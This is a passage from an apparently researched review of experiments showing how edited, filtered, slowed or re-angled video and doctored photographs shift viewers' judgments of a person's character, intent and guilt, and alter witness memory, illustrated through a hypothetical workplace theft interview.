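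For inferred liking, the standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 0.08 to 0.58 points, so the true effect could be trivial or substantial. The reported p-value was 0.01, and a strict correction for testing four ratings would require a value below 0.0125, so the result passes narrowly, if at all. The evidence that matching smiles affected attraction and conversation is stronger (p = 0.001 and 0.0001), but the finding on inferred liking matters more for records. Analysing the raw ratings without the adjustment gave similar results.

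### Job applicants animated from a photograph

A much larger experiment on job interviews, also from 2024, changed faces much more. The researchers asked 159 Swiss and Indian men and women for a selfie, then used deepfake software to animate each picture with movements from another video. In one version, the applicant looked at the viewer, nodded and smiled while listening to an interview question. In the other, the applicant looked away without nodding or smiling. The 823 observers each watched one video of each kind.

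| Rating | Looking, nodding, smiling | Looking away, no nod or smile | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.54 | 2.80 | 1.3 |
| Warmth | 3.56 | 2.82 | 1.2 |
| Overall impression, including hireability | 3.54 | 2.32 | 1.7 |

The published effect sizes (0.90, 0.87 and 1.12) are lower because the researchers divided by the spread of the differences between each observer's two ratings, not by the spread of individual scores. The effects are very large by either method.

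A subtle edit would probably have much less effect. Looking away while someone asks you a question is rude, so observers were comparing an attentive applicant with an inattentive one. The software also changed three behaviours at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. An earlier pooled analysis of job-interview studies, which the researchers cite, found that gaze had the strongest association with good outcomes and did not confirm any benefit from smiling. The unexpressive videos also looked less real (3.08 against 3.41, on a scale with a midpoint of 3), which may be part of the reason observers rated those applicants lower.

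The applicants were listening, as people being questioned do for long stretches of a recorded interview. An editor could remove the shop worker's nods and turn her eyes away while the manager speaks, without changing her answers, and she might then seem not to care about the accusation. The observers' ratings suggest that people judge this kind of behaviour harshly, at least in job applicants.

The effect held for men and women and for Swiss and Indian applicants. When the faces were unexpressive, observers rated Indian applicants 0.20 points warmer than Swiss ones. The researchers suggest that observers rely on general assumptions about people when a face gives them little information. If they are right, an edit that flattens an expression could increase the influence of viewers' prejudices, even though it adds nothing hostile to the face.

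### Filters that flatten or hide a face

In *Filtering out Empathy*, Schmidt (2025) tested whether AI filters that make a person's expression in a video more neutral reduce empathy, and whether people choose them to make it easier to give less. Participants chose between an authentic video and a filtered one, and decided about a donation after watching. In the initial study, the filters had no significant effect on empathy or donations. Schmidt planned to follow it with stronger filters and more emotional videos.

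Schmidt's later work appeared as a short paper at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to *Reconfiguring Empathy*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, neutralising filters modestly increased empathy and donations, while filters that made people look sad or angry had almost no effect. One suggested explanation is that viewers find a calmer face more credible or less demanding. The summary gives no sample size or effect size, so the increase deserves little weight for now. But the two results together suggest that an editor who made a face look more neutral to reduce sympathy could not count on that result.

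Schmidt's participants also knew about the filters because they had to choose whether to use them. People who know software has altered a face may correct for the change or look for other clues. The daters had no reason to do either, so Schmidt's null result does not contradict the effect on inferred liking.

*The Filtered Appeal* (2024) used filters to make a male and a female actor more attractive in a video asking for donations. Viewers who found the person more attractive and trustworthy were more willing to give. Beauty filters don't change the expression, so this is evidence more about looks than about apparent feelings.

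Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) hid the face altogether in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*. In the first of three experiments, 200 people decided ten times how to split two dollars, each time with a different partner. They knew the researchers would pay out one of these decisions. Some saw a clear photograph of each partner, and others saw a heavily pixelated version. The second group gave 14 cents less on average. In the second experiment, 211 people saw both kinds of picture in turn and gave 29 cents less to partners whose pictures were pixelated.

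In the third experiment, another 200 people talked to each partner for 30 seconds over live video. In about half of the calls, chosen at random, software blurred the partner's moving face. Participants gave blurred partners 17 cents less. Across the three experiments, blurring increased selfishness by about 15%.

In a second game, people divided the two dollars between their partner and the World Food Programme. Blurring made no difference in the first experiment, moved about 20 cents from the partner to the charity in the second, and moved about 23 cents from the charity to the partner in the third. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. A live conversation may have made even a blurred partner seem more real than a distant charity.

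These experiments show that altering how a person looks in a live call can change how others treat them when real money is involved. Blurring is obvious, so the experiments cannot show what a hidden change of expression would do. Blurring also removes both the partner's identity and their expression, so the experiments don't show which loss mattered to people.

*Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026) partly separates the effect of expression from that of identity. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Some saw their partner's live expressions on a simple cartoon avatar that showed nothing else about the partner's face. Among these players, cooperation recovered after a betrayal. Expression can therefore matter even when the face is anonymous,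 and software that passes on the wrong expression could affect whether two people cooperate.

### When viewers can see that something is wrong

Software sometimes distorts a face by accident. Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson studied faults in video calls, such as frozen pictures, distorted faces and echoes, in a *Nature* paper from December 2025. Their press release (Nature Asia, 2025) says that such faults can affect hiring decisions, trust in medical advice and parole decisions. According to Scimex's *Video call glitches could have life-altering consequences*, the most harmful faults were those that broke the illusion of meeting in person and made the call feel uncanny.

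These findings concern visible faults, which a successful subtle edit does not have. But an imperfect edit may leave a mouth that slips against the cheek, or eyes that jump between frames. Viewers who notice such faults without realising the clip was edited might think worse of the person, whatever expression the editor intended. They might do the same when an unedited clip has lost quality through compression. People with poor internet connections are more exposed to this risk, and the researchers warn that such faults could add to existing inequalities.

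### Does it matter whether someone looks at the camera?

A webcam usually sits above the screen, so if you look at the other person's face during a call, you seem to be looking down. If you look at the lens, you seem to make eye contact but cannot see them. Gaze correction hides this mismatch, which would otherwise appear in any recording of the call. If the shop manager had questioned the worker by video, an uncorrected recording would show her looking down whenever she looked at him, and someone in head office might think she was ashamed.

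Shinya, Yamane and colleagues (2024), in *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview*, found a large penalty for looking down. Twelve Japanese students each gave the same prepared interview answers twice, once looking at the camera and once looking at the screen. The researchers also made voice-only versions. Evaluators with full-time jobs then rated all twelve students, four in each format, on six qualities. (The paper gives the number of evaluators as 38 in one place and 37 in another, and the statistics fit 37.)

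Students who looked at the screen scored lower on all six measures, including hireability (d = 1.16). Students who looked at the camera did no better than those whom evaluators only heard (d = 0.09), and those who were only heard did much better than those who looked at the screen (d = 1.28). So looking down lowered students' scores, but eye contact did not raise them above those for voice alone. In Hiroshima University's *Study suggests at-camera gaze can increase scores in simulated interviews*, Shinya advises interviewees, "do NOT keep your eyes on the screen".

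The penalty was larger for female students and among female evaluators on some likeability ratings, but not on hireability. Shinya and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the groups were small. The effect sizes also look bigger than they would on ordinary ratings because the researchers standardised the scores and averaged each evaluator's ratings of four students, which removes much of the usual variation between people. These values should therefore not go into the threshold calculation for verdicts.

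Two studies found smaller effects. In *The importance of gaze control during online interviews* (2025), managers watched a recording of one applicant, who looked either into the camera or down towards the question on the screen. They thought the applicant was more competent when looking at the camera, but no more trustworthy or well-meaning. In *Investigating the Effects of Simulated Eye Contact in Video Call Interviews*, Jelson, Tausif and colleagues (2025) ran a live mock interview in which participants questioned a person working with the researchers, who looked at the camera half the time. They then showed interview videos to a larger group of people with interviewing experience. Looking at the camera made little difference to the evaluations in either the live interview or the videos.

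In all these studies the interviewees moved their own eyes, but two other projects used gaze correction software. Casablanca.ai, which sells such software, describes one of them on its page *Scientific studies*. For a 2025 doctoral thesis at Humboldt University of Berlin, Antonia Müller tested the company's product with 52 reviewers, who gave 1,040 ratings. According to the company, applicants with corrected gaze seemed more engaged, and reviewers were more willing to stay in contact with them. The thesis also examined how likeable and competent the applicants seemed, but the company, which has a reason to publicise only favourable findings, reports no result for either.

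In the other project, Roghanizad ran two experiments on whether people can predict if a stranger will cooperate. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Can we judge cooperativeness over Zoom?* summarises them. Pairs of strangers met in person or by video, then predicted whether the other would cooperate. The second experiment added video calls with gaze correction. People who had met in person predicted much better than those who had talked by video, whose guesses were no better than chance. Gaze correction did not noticeably help. The in-person result agrees with *We can see inside* (2016), in which people predicted accurately after talking face to face, when they knew beforehand that they would play a cooperation game.

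| Study | Who changed the gaze | What people judged | Effect of apparent eye contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinya and colleagues | twelve students, filmed twice | hireability and five other qualities, from recordings | large, compared with looking down |
| *The importance of gaze control during online interviews* | one applicant | competence, trustworthiness and goodwill, from a recording | higher competence only |
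| Jelson and colleagues | interviewee | overall evaluation, live and from recordings | little |
| Müller, as Casablanca.ai reports | software | engagement and wish to stay in contact | higher |
| Roghanizad | software | whether a partner would cooperate, after a live call | no gain in accuracy |

### Why the gaze studies disagree

Roghanizad's experiment measured accuracy, while the others measured how favourable an impression people formed, so their results conflict less than they seem to. If half of all partners cooperate and viewers, who can't tell who will, predict cooperation for 60% of them, the viewers will be right half the time. If gaze correction makes everybody look friendlier and viewers predict cooperation for 75%, they will still be right half the time. So a gaze edit could change many judgments without making them more accurate, and an experiment that scored only accuracy would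 not detect the change.

The conflict between the results of Shinya and colleagues and those of Jelson and colleagues is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that live interviewers pay less attention to the other person's eyes than people who only watch, because they have to think about their next question. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jelson and colleagues' second study used recordings and still found little effect.

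The angle of the gaze may matter more. For *Don't Look at the Camera* (2024), researchers photographed actors looking above, at and below a camera placed at normal monitor distance, and asked people which pictures showed eye contact. Looking just below the lens gave the strongest impression of eye contact. Someone whose call window is directly under the camera may therefore seem to make eye contact while looking at the screen. A typical student in the Hiroshima experiment looked about 21 degrees further down in the screen condition than in the camera condition, which is about 20 centimetres lower at a distance of 55 centimetres. If Jelson's interviewee looked only slightly below the lens when not looking at the camera, evaluators would have had much less to notice.

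The Hiroshima design also gave evaluators few other cues. Shinya and colleagues told the students not to change their expressions or use gestures, and the students kept their eyes down for the whole answer. People in ordinary conversation glance away and back, nod and smile, so any one cue probably matters less. Evaluators also saw both kinds of video in one session, which may have drawn attention to the difference, although none said afterwards that they had guessed the purpose.

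Culture is another possible cause, but the direction of its effect is unclear. Shinya and colleagues cite research in which East Asian viewers found faces that made eye contact angrier and less approachable than Western viewers did. That would predict a smaller benefit from looking at the camera in Japan, yet the Japanese evaluators marked candidates down heavily for a downcast gaze. One wrote that a candidate who does not look at the camera "does not appeal to me". The researchers think job interviews may create their own expectations, because employers want applicants to show enthusiasm.

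A steady downward gaze probably hurts the impression a person makes on video, while small deviations from the lens probably matter little. Gaze correction would therefore be most useful, and most misleading, for someone who spent a recorded call looking well below the camera, perhaps reading from notes. The evidence doesn't yet show how much the software would improve the impression. Lowered eyelids alone can make a face look sad, so software that moved the pupils but left the lids half closed might not have the effect that Shinya's students achieved by looking up.

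Troje, a researcher at York University in Canada, argues that filters that change only the eyes cannot restore natural eye contact, because in a real meeting each person's view of the other changes as either one moves. Troje would replace them with systems that track the user's head and shift the picture to match. This objection matters a great deal for a call but much less for a recording, because a viewer in head office cannot exchange glances with the worker and only has to believe that she was looking at the manager.

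## Mock-juror experiments on expression, video playback and guilt

Mock jurors are study participants who decide on a verdict or sentence in an invented or past case. Their decisions have no real consequences, but unlike the daters and job evaluators in the previous section, they judge an accusation and usually have other evidence to weigh against what they see.

The shop manager who watches the clip has to decide whether the worker took the cash, what sort of person she is and what should happen to her. One of these judgments can change without the others. If the worker smiles, he may like her more and let her off with a warning while remaining just as sure that she took the cash. An experiment that finds an effect on punishment therefore doesn't show an effect on judgments of guilt.

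The experiments on expression used photographs, actors or written descriptions of a defendant. In the experiments that measured intent most directly, researchers changed the speed or viewpoint of the footage, not the face.

### Smiling photographs

LaFrance and Hecht (1995) asked 136 college students to act as members of a disciplinary panel and judge a student accused of cheating. According to OnlineStatBook, a statistics textbook that uses the experiment as an example, each participant received a file containing a letter from the committee's chairperson, a summary of the evidence, and background on the accused, including her academic record and a colour photograph. The photograph showed one of two women with a neutral face or one of three kinds of smile, and 34 participants saw each expression.

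Participants answered five questions about how likely the student was to be guilty and how severe her punishment should be, and the researchers combined the answers into one "leniency score". That score alone can't show whether a smile made people doubt the student's guilt or excuse it. But LaFrance and Hecht found that participants who saw a smile treated her more leniently even though they were no less convinced of her guilt. In the Los Angeles Times' *Smile and the Jury Smiles With You*, LaFrance explained that most participants found the student guilty, but those who saw her smiling generally wanted a lighter punishment than expulsion. LaFrance repeated the test and got the same result. In her view, a smile suggests that someone is "basically trustworthy", and this impression of their character affects the punishment. *Smile and Punishment* (Forgas, O'Connor and Morris, 1983), an earlier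 experiment with 217 participants, also found that people were more lenient towards wrongdoers who smiled.

Most participants believed the charge anyway, so the smile had little chance of creating doubt. It might have a larger effect when the evidence is as weak as it was against the shop worker.

The photograph also came from the student's file and had nothing to do with the accusation. A smile during questioning is a reaction to the accusation, and a manager could easily take it for contempt. LaFrance and Hecht's result therefore applies better to an edited identity photograph than to an edited interview.

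Untrustworthy-looking defendants receive harsher punishment in real cases, including death sentences. According to WCLK's *In Court, Your Face Could Determine Your Fate* (2015), convicted murderers whose faces people judged untrustworthy were more likely than those with trustworthy faces to be on death row instead of serving life. This is only a correlation, and the crimes may also have differed.

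### Remorse, anger and a blank face

MacLin, Downs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect Of Defendant Facial Expression On Mock Juror Decision-Making*, showed mock jurors photographs of a defendant with different facial expressions. Verdicts were more lenient when he looked remorseful than when he looked angry. A lawyer's summary, Regan Law's *How does a defendant’s facial expression affect jury verdicts?*, reports that 60% of jurors who saw the remorseful face voted for manslaughter, as did all those who saw the neutral face. The only votes for second-degree murder came from jurors who saw the angry face. These figures are second-hand, and such lopsided results often come from small groups, so the percentages are less reliable than the order of the three expressions. An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Downs and MacLin (2002), *The Effects of Defendant Demeanor on Jury Decision-Making*,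 found that a defendant's demeanour swayed mock jurors most when they saw it in photographs.

In American law, the difference between manslaughter and murder usually depends on the defendant's state of mind, so an angry face may have made the killing seem more deliberate. But jurors could also have chosen the harsher verdict simply because they disliked the man, and a single vote doesn't show which reason applied.

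*Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions* (Corwin and colleagues, 2012) studied only punishment, because participants knew that a jury had already convicted the defendant. An actor played a robber who had killed a shop attendant. In some versions he apologised for the death and the pain he had caused, and in others he mainly regretted the opportunities he had missed. While the judge instructed the jury, the defendant either cried, looked down and hung his head, or he kept eye contact, looked around in boredom, passed notes to his lawyer and smiled. The 184 students included in the analysis chose between life without parole and the death penalty.

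Students rated the man's remorse at 4.00 out of 5 when he cried and looked down, and 3.34 when he did not (d = 0.56, calculated from the published averages and spreads). His words did not reliably change this rating. Body language alone did not affect the sentence, but students were more lenient when the man's words and behaviour did not match. Corwin and colleagues suggest that a defendant whose words and tears agreed may have seemed to be acting.

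The result is a reason not to assume that a visible change of expression affects the decision, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect. About 77% of the students chose a life sentence. If each standard deviation of apparent remorse shifted the sentence by 0.3 standard deviations, the share choosing life would rise by about five percentage points, which groups of around 90 people would usually be too small to detect. A published commentary, *Perception of Remorse by Mock Jurors in a Capital Murder Trial*, points out that the students' average age was under 19, whereas the average American juror is 43.

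Van Doorn and Kunst (2025), in *The 'emotional defendant effect'*, reviewed 32 experiments on defendants' emotions. They concluded that showing emotion may help a defendant compared with showing none, but that this depends on the emotion and the circumstances. The table lists five of the experiments.

| Experiment | What differed | Belief in guilt | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath and colleagues, 2004, first study (178 students) | low, moderate or high emotion | rated guiltier with low than with moderate emotion, but verdicts did not differ | no difference |
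| Heath and colleagues, 2004, second study (286 students) | low, moderate or high emotion | no direct effect | longer with low emotion |
| Douglass and colleagues, 2016, first study (60 students) | flat or emotional suspect | higher for the flat suspect, but only if participants expected emotion | no difference |
| Jehle and colleagues, 2009 (188 students) | remorseful or remorseless defendant | remorse helped a defendant who denied the crime and hurt one who gave no explanation | no difference |
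| DeCelles and colleagues, 2021, study 3 (708 online participants) | angry or calm, described in writing | higher for the angry person | not measured |

Van Doorn and Kunst describe two theories that could explain such results. According to expectancy violation theory, people expect someone in a given position to behave in certain ways, and they suspect anyone who doesn't. This fits the result of Douglass and colleagues, whose participants held a flat manner against the suspect only after learning that he had been emotional with the police. According to affect control theory, observers use a person's emotions to judge how their conduct relates to their character. Remorse suggests that the crime was out of character, which may shorten a sentence, but it also suggests responsibility, which may make a guilty verdict more likely. An editor who made the shop worker look sorry might therefore reduce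 her penalty but strengthen the belief that she took the money.

In three of DeCelles and colleagues' experiments, participants read about a man accused of armed robbery. They thought him less authentic and less trustworthy when he was angry than when he was calm, and therefore guiltier. They judged him even guiltier when he stayed silent. In another experiment, 136 legal professionals also rated an angry or silent person as guiltier than a calm one, so legal experience did not remove the effect.

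The evidence is weak overall. Van Doorn and Kunst scored each experiment from 0 to 5 for quality, and 27 of the 32 scored 2 or less. Only six had at least 50 people in each group, and 23 used university students. In 19 experiments, participants only read about the defendant's emotion. A sentence such as "he showed no emotion" draws attention to something that a person watching a video might never notice, so these experiments could overstate the effect of facial expressions.

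Van Doorn and Kunst list text, video and audio as the ways researchers conveyed emotion, and mention no expressions edited by software. They searched for studies in August 2023, before most of the experiments in the previous section appeared, so a newer study using edited expressions may exist. Studies of deepfake confessions, which a later section covers, test something else because the deepfakes change a person's words. For now, any estimate of how an AI-edited smile affects a verdict has to combine findings about faces with findings about actors and photographs.

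### Does demeanour deserve this weight?

Research on deception gives jurors little reason to look for signs of lying in a defendant's face. Sporer and Schwandt (2007) pooled studies of nonverbal behaviour and found that only three of eleven behaviours were reliably linked to deception. Liars nodded less and moved their hands and legs less. Smiling and eye contact, the two cues that software most easily changes, were not reliable signs. The three reliable links are also averages over many people, and a viewer who sees one short clip doesn't know how much the person normally nods.

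Courts may legitimately consider remorse when choosing a sentence, but someone has to recognise it first. In a chapter summarised in the American Judges Association's *Remorse & Judging* (2020), Susan Bandes, a law professor at DePaul University, writes that judges rely on demeanour, body language and the defendant's statement before sentencing. She describes their interpretations as "rife with implicit assumptions and unstated rules". Greberman and Berryessa (2025) observe that one judge may find a defendant's remorse genuine while another may not. Disagreement about what remorse means is a theme of the law-review study *Judging Remorse*.

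Bandes also argues that no good evidence shows that people can judge remorse from a face or body language, and that such judgments are especially unreliable across racial and cultural divides. In an interview with WPR, a public radio network, she proposed telling jurors that facial expression "is really not a window into the soul".

Jurors can misread a defendant's face even without any editing. A juror who helped convict Ronald Cotton of rape said afterwards that his complete lack of emotion over the eight-day trial had made him look guilty. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. An innocent man may show no emotion because he is frightened, his lawyer told him to stay calm, or he expects the truth to come out.

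An edited expression can do more damage than a real one, even though both are unreliable cues, because the editor chooses which way it misleads. A real expression depends in some way on the person, and its errors fall in different directions in different cases.

### Slow motion and perceived intent

Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, tested whether changing only the speed of a recording affects judgments of intent. Their four experiments, with 1,610 participants in total, used surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Participants who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than those who saw it at regular speed.

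Participants watched a football clip of a banned helmet-to-helmet tackle. According to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, those who saw it in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet, had more of a plan to do so and had more opportunity to avoid it.

To estimate how the murder footage might affect a jury, the researchers used participants' answers to simulate 1,000 twelve-person juries for each speed. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 of the regular-speed juries began deliberations unanimously ready to convict, compared with 150 of the slow-motion juries. If jurors decide independently, these figures imply that about 76% of individuals favoured conviction at regular speed and about 85% in slow motion. That is a shift of roughly 0.34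 standard deviations in the threshold model from the first section, but it nearly quadruples the number of juries that start out unanimous because all twelve jurors must agree.

Caruso and colleagues argue that slow motion makes an act seem more intentional because viewers feel that the person had longer to think before acting. Knowing how many seconds had really passed reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Converse told the University of Virginia's news service that viewers "could not get over the feeling that events had unfolded more slowly" (Samarrai, 2016, *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading*).

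John Lewis had already raised this argument when he appealed his conviction for killing a police officer in a Philadelphia Dunkin' Donuts. His lawyer argued that repeated slow-motion replay had made a reflex look like intent. Prosecutors replied that jurors had seen a timer on the slowed video and had also watched it at regular speed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected the appeal.

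Caruso and colleagues tested both of these safeguards. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, seeing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it. In the simulations, juries that had seen both were still about 55% more likely to reach a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder than juries that had seen only regular speed.

### Do the slow-motion results hold up?

In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) repeated part of the work as a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed their plan before they had results. They showed people four basketball fouls at original speed, half speed and quarter speed. One of two groups saw a label giving the speed. Everyone rated from 0 to 10 how intentional each foul was and how much time the player seemed to have.

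Fouls looked more intentional at quarter speed than at original speed, both in the planned sample of 40 people (d = 0.48) and in all 102 who completed the study (d = 0.28). These effect sizes, like those published for the animated job applicants, are not directly comparable with most others given here. At half speed, ratings of intent did not rise reliably. People who saw the speed label gave lower ratings overall in the larger sample, but slowing the video raised their ratings as much as it raised other people's.

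The results partly supported the felt-time explanation. People who thought the player had more time also rated the foul as more intentional (r = 0.57), but estimates of how many seconds the foul lasted were unrelated to intent. Hüttner and colleagues suggest that people may track a vague sense of "plenty of time" separately from clock time, which would explain why a timer helps so little. They also note that participants rated felt time and intent together, which may have encouraged them to make the two ratings match.

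The result was different for professional referees. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, showed 80 elite English officials 60 incidents from foreign leagues, including fouls, yellow-card offences and red-card offences. The officials watched each incident twice, then judged whether the contact was deliberate. They called it deliberate 53.8% of the time when both viewings were at quarter speed and 56.3% when both were in real time, which is not a reliable difference. Slow motion did make them harsher on red-card incidents and more lenient on yellow-card ones.

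Mather and Breivik criticise the American football experiment for using a single clip and online participants with no expertise. But every clip in their own comparison lasted six seconds, so the slowed version showed only a second and a half of action and left out most of the build-up. Officials may have judged the slowed tackles differently because they saw less of what led to them.

In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz and colleagues, 2018), referees were more likely to choose a harsher card after watching a tackle in slow motion, especially a high-impact one. This doesn't show that they saw more intent, since a referee might punish a tackle more harshly because the contact looks more violent.

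Most jurors are more like Caruso's participants than like professional referees, so the original finding remains a reasonable guide to a courtroom. The size of the effect is less certain because it probably depends on the incident. It is also hard to say which speed gives the right answer, because nobody knows how intentional a foul really was and Hüttner's participants spotted more of the fouls in slow motion. Slowing a recording may help viewers see what someone did but mislead them about what the person intended.

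Vision researchers at the University of Lincoln, in *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, offer another mechanism. People who watch slow motion adapt to it until the slowed action looks normal. In the Lincoln experiments, this happened after 30 seconds of viewing with short refreshers. A viewer who has adapted might see an action that looks normal but takes four times as long, and conclude that the person performing it had time to think. The researchers advise courts to keep slow-motion viewing short and avoid repeating it. In Mather and Breivik's experiment, the order in which officials saw the slow and real-time versions made little difference to their judgments of intent, but each clip lasted only six seconds. A jury that watches the same shooting twenty times would have much more time to adapt.

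### Where the camera stands

Viewers also judge intent differently when they see the same act from another position. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) ran eight experiments with 2,119 people. A body camera sits on a police officer's chest, so it shows little of the officer. A dash camera films from a car and usually shows the officer's whole body.

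In the first experiment, 250 people each watched three silent clips of real police incidents, all from one type of camera. Compared with the other viewers, those who saw body-camera footage rated the officers' actions as less intentional (d = 0.43), blamed the officers less (d = 0.63) and recommended less punishment (d = 0.76). The researchers then staged a scene in which one person bumped into another and filmed it from both camera positions at once. Body-camera viewers again saw less intent, whether the actors were male or female.

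One possible reason for the gap between cameras is that viewers who see through the officer's eyes take the officer's side and want to avoid blame. Turner and colleagues tested this by asking some participants to imagine themselves in the officer's place. This should have narrowed the gap by giving dash-camera viewers the officer's perspective too, but it did not. A desire to avoid blame should also matter more when someone gets hurt, yet the gap was about the same whether an innocent person was injured or police only stopped a suspect.

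The researchers' preferred explanation is visual salience, the idea that people pay attention to human bodies and attribute more intention to someone they can see acting. To test it, they filmed simple deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup or kicking a bin. The average rating of intent was 4.97 when the camera wearer's arms or feet were out of view, 6.46 when they were visible, and 6.40 for the dash camera. To the researchers' surprise, adding the wearer's name and photograph to the version without visible limbs did not close the gap. They suggest that movement carries information about intention that a still picture cannot.

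In the last experiment, which came closest to a legal decision, 203 Illinois residents eligible for jury duty read a redacted police report. It described an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic, startling the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Some participants then watched a video of the incident. All participants rated the officer's intent and decided whether to indict him on four charges.

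| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dash camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of intent | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Would indict for battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |
| Would indict for official misconduct | 79% | 65% | 79% |

Differences between the groups were reliable for every charge except official misconduct. But people who read only the report saw the least intent and were among the most willing to indict. Overall, ratings of intent only weakly predicted the decision to indict. Turner and colleagues think that people who read the report may have imagined something worse than the video showed. A change in perceived intent does not necessarily bring a matching change in charges, even when the same people make both judgments on the same day.

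Across all eight experiments, the average correlation between camera type and perceived intent was 0.30 (d of about 0.63). The researchers say they reported every experiment they ran, which guards against selective reporting. But the same team ran all eight, so they are not independent replications.

The shop's camera probably films from a corner of the ceiling. If it shows the worker clearly but only the manager's shoulder, salience would make her behaviour look more deliberate than his. Cropping the clip, which ordinary software has long been able to do, could have a similar effect. It would not change anyone's expression or any of the remaining pixels, so a viewer who found both people's words and faces unchanged would have no reason to object.

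### Slow motion made with AI

If a security camera records 15 frames per second and the footage is played at quarter speed in ordinary slow motion, viewers see fewer than four frames each second. The playback is jerky, which reminds them that they are not watching the event as it happened. Frame interpolation can make the clip run smoothly at 30 frames per second, but software then has to generate seven of every eight frames.

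The experiments above did not compare generated frames with real ones, so the effects of generated frames can only be inferred. Smoother slow motion might look more natural and strengthen the impression that the person had time to think. At quarter speed, viewers also spend seven-eighths of their time looking at frames the software estimated. If jurors use those frames to decide whether a hand was moving towards a gun, or whether the worker began to smile before or after the question, they may be examining a movement that the software supplied.

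Hidden changes of speed are a separate danger, because anyone can slow a clip on a phone and people are poor at noticing altered speed. *Time and video speed perception* (2025) cites research in which participants' estimates of the original speed were off by up to 12%. Many viewers would probably miss a slowdown of that size, but it might not affect judgments of intent much, since Hüttner and colleagues found no reliable effect even at half speed. Slowing only the half-second before a shove might make viewers feel that more time had passed, with a smaller change to the clip, but no experiment described here tested that. Such an edit would be easier to hide in silent security footage than in the worker's interview, where the voice would have to match the picture.

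Disclosed slow motion is the more likely problem. A party in court may openly offer an AI-smoothed clip, and judges have begun to rule on AI-enhanced video, as a later section explains. Labeling the playback speed would be honest, but neither Caruso's timer nor Hüttner's label removed the effect of slow motion. Showing the original clip at normal speed helped somewhat, and the original also has the advantage of containing only frames from the camera.

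## Experiments on edited pictures and witness memory

The shop manager questioned the worker himself, so he has his own memory of her face as well as the clip. If he watches an edited version a week later and an employment tribunal then asks him how she behaved, he could describe the smile in the edited clip and sincerely believe he was describing the interview.

Psychologists study this risk by showing people false pictures of something they saw, or of something that never happened to them, and then asking what they remember. Most of the edits in these experiments added people or objects, or put a real person into an invented scene. In two experiments, researchers changed a facial expression, but they made other changes at the same time. None of the researchers in any of these experiments asked participants what a recorded person had meant to do.

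### How a later picture gets into a memory

The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information that someone encounters after an event distorts their memory of it. The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus first established it. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which people watched a recording of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Those asked about one car having "smashed" into the other gave higher estimates than those asked about it having "hit" the other. They were also more likely to report broken glass, although the recording showed none.

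An edited clip could affect the manager's memory in several ways. The edited face might replace the real one, so that even careful questioning could not bring the original back. The two might blend. If the worker did not smile and the clip shows a broad smile, for example, he might remember a faint one. Or he might keep both memories but mistake the face on the screen for the one he saw in the back office.

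This last possibility comes from the source-monitoring framework, a theory of how people tell memories from other mental images. Wade, Garry and colleagues explain in *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories* that people evaluate a mental image and then decide whether it came from experience, imagination or a dream. They usually do this quickly and without noticing, relying on clues such as how vivid, detailed and plausible the image is. A subtle edit leaves the rest of the clip unchanged, so the manager's false memory of the smile would come with correct details.

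He may also never have noticed her mouth because he was thinking about his next question. The clip would then add a false detail to his memory without erasing a true one, but his testimony would be just as wrong.

The misinformation effect applies only to people who know something about the event from another source. Someone in head office who has seen only the edited clip may remember it perfectly, and the error is in the clip itself.

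### Doctored photographs

In 2002 the psychologist Kimberley Wade and three colleagues tested whether a doctored photograph could make people remember an entire event that never happened. They recruited 20 students in New Zealand through relatives, who secretly supplied childhood photographs. Once a student's family had confirmed that the student had never been in a hot-air balloon, the researchers pasted one of the student's pictures into a photograph of one. The students discussed this picture and three real ones in three interviews over one to two weeks. If they could not remember the ride, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes and imagine the weather, the people with them and the view over the side. The students also took the pictures home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

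None of the students remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. Seven gave at least a partial account by the end of the first interview, and ten (50%) did so by the end of the third. Four of the ten had clear false memories that included details not shown in the photograph. One described a ride that cost about ten dollars and a parent taking the picture from the ground. The other six elaborated on the scene but did not remember the flight itself. On average, the ten were 45% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 91% for real events they remembered.

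Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Scandinavian variation in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*. Nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event.

The photograph was not the only cause of these memories. In a later balloon experiment by Wade and colleagues, no one reported anything false until the interviewer had asked them to imagine the ride. The students were also trying to remember an event from when they were four to eight, and had no clear memory of that day to contradict the picture. The manager would be trying to remember an interview from last week, but he might also spend evenings going over it in his mind, especially if he expects to testify.

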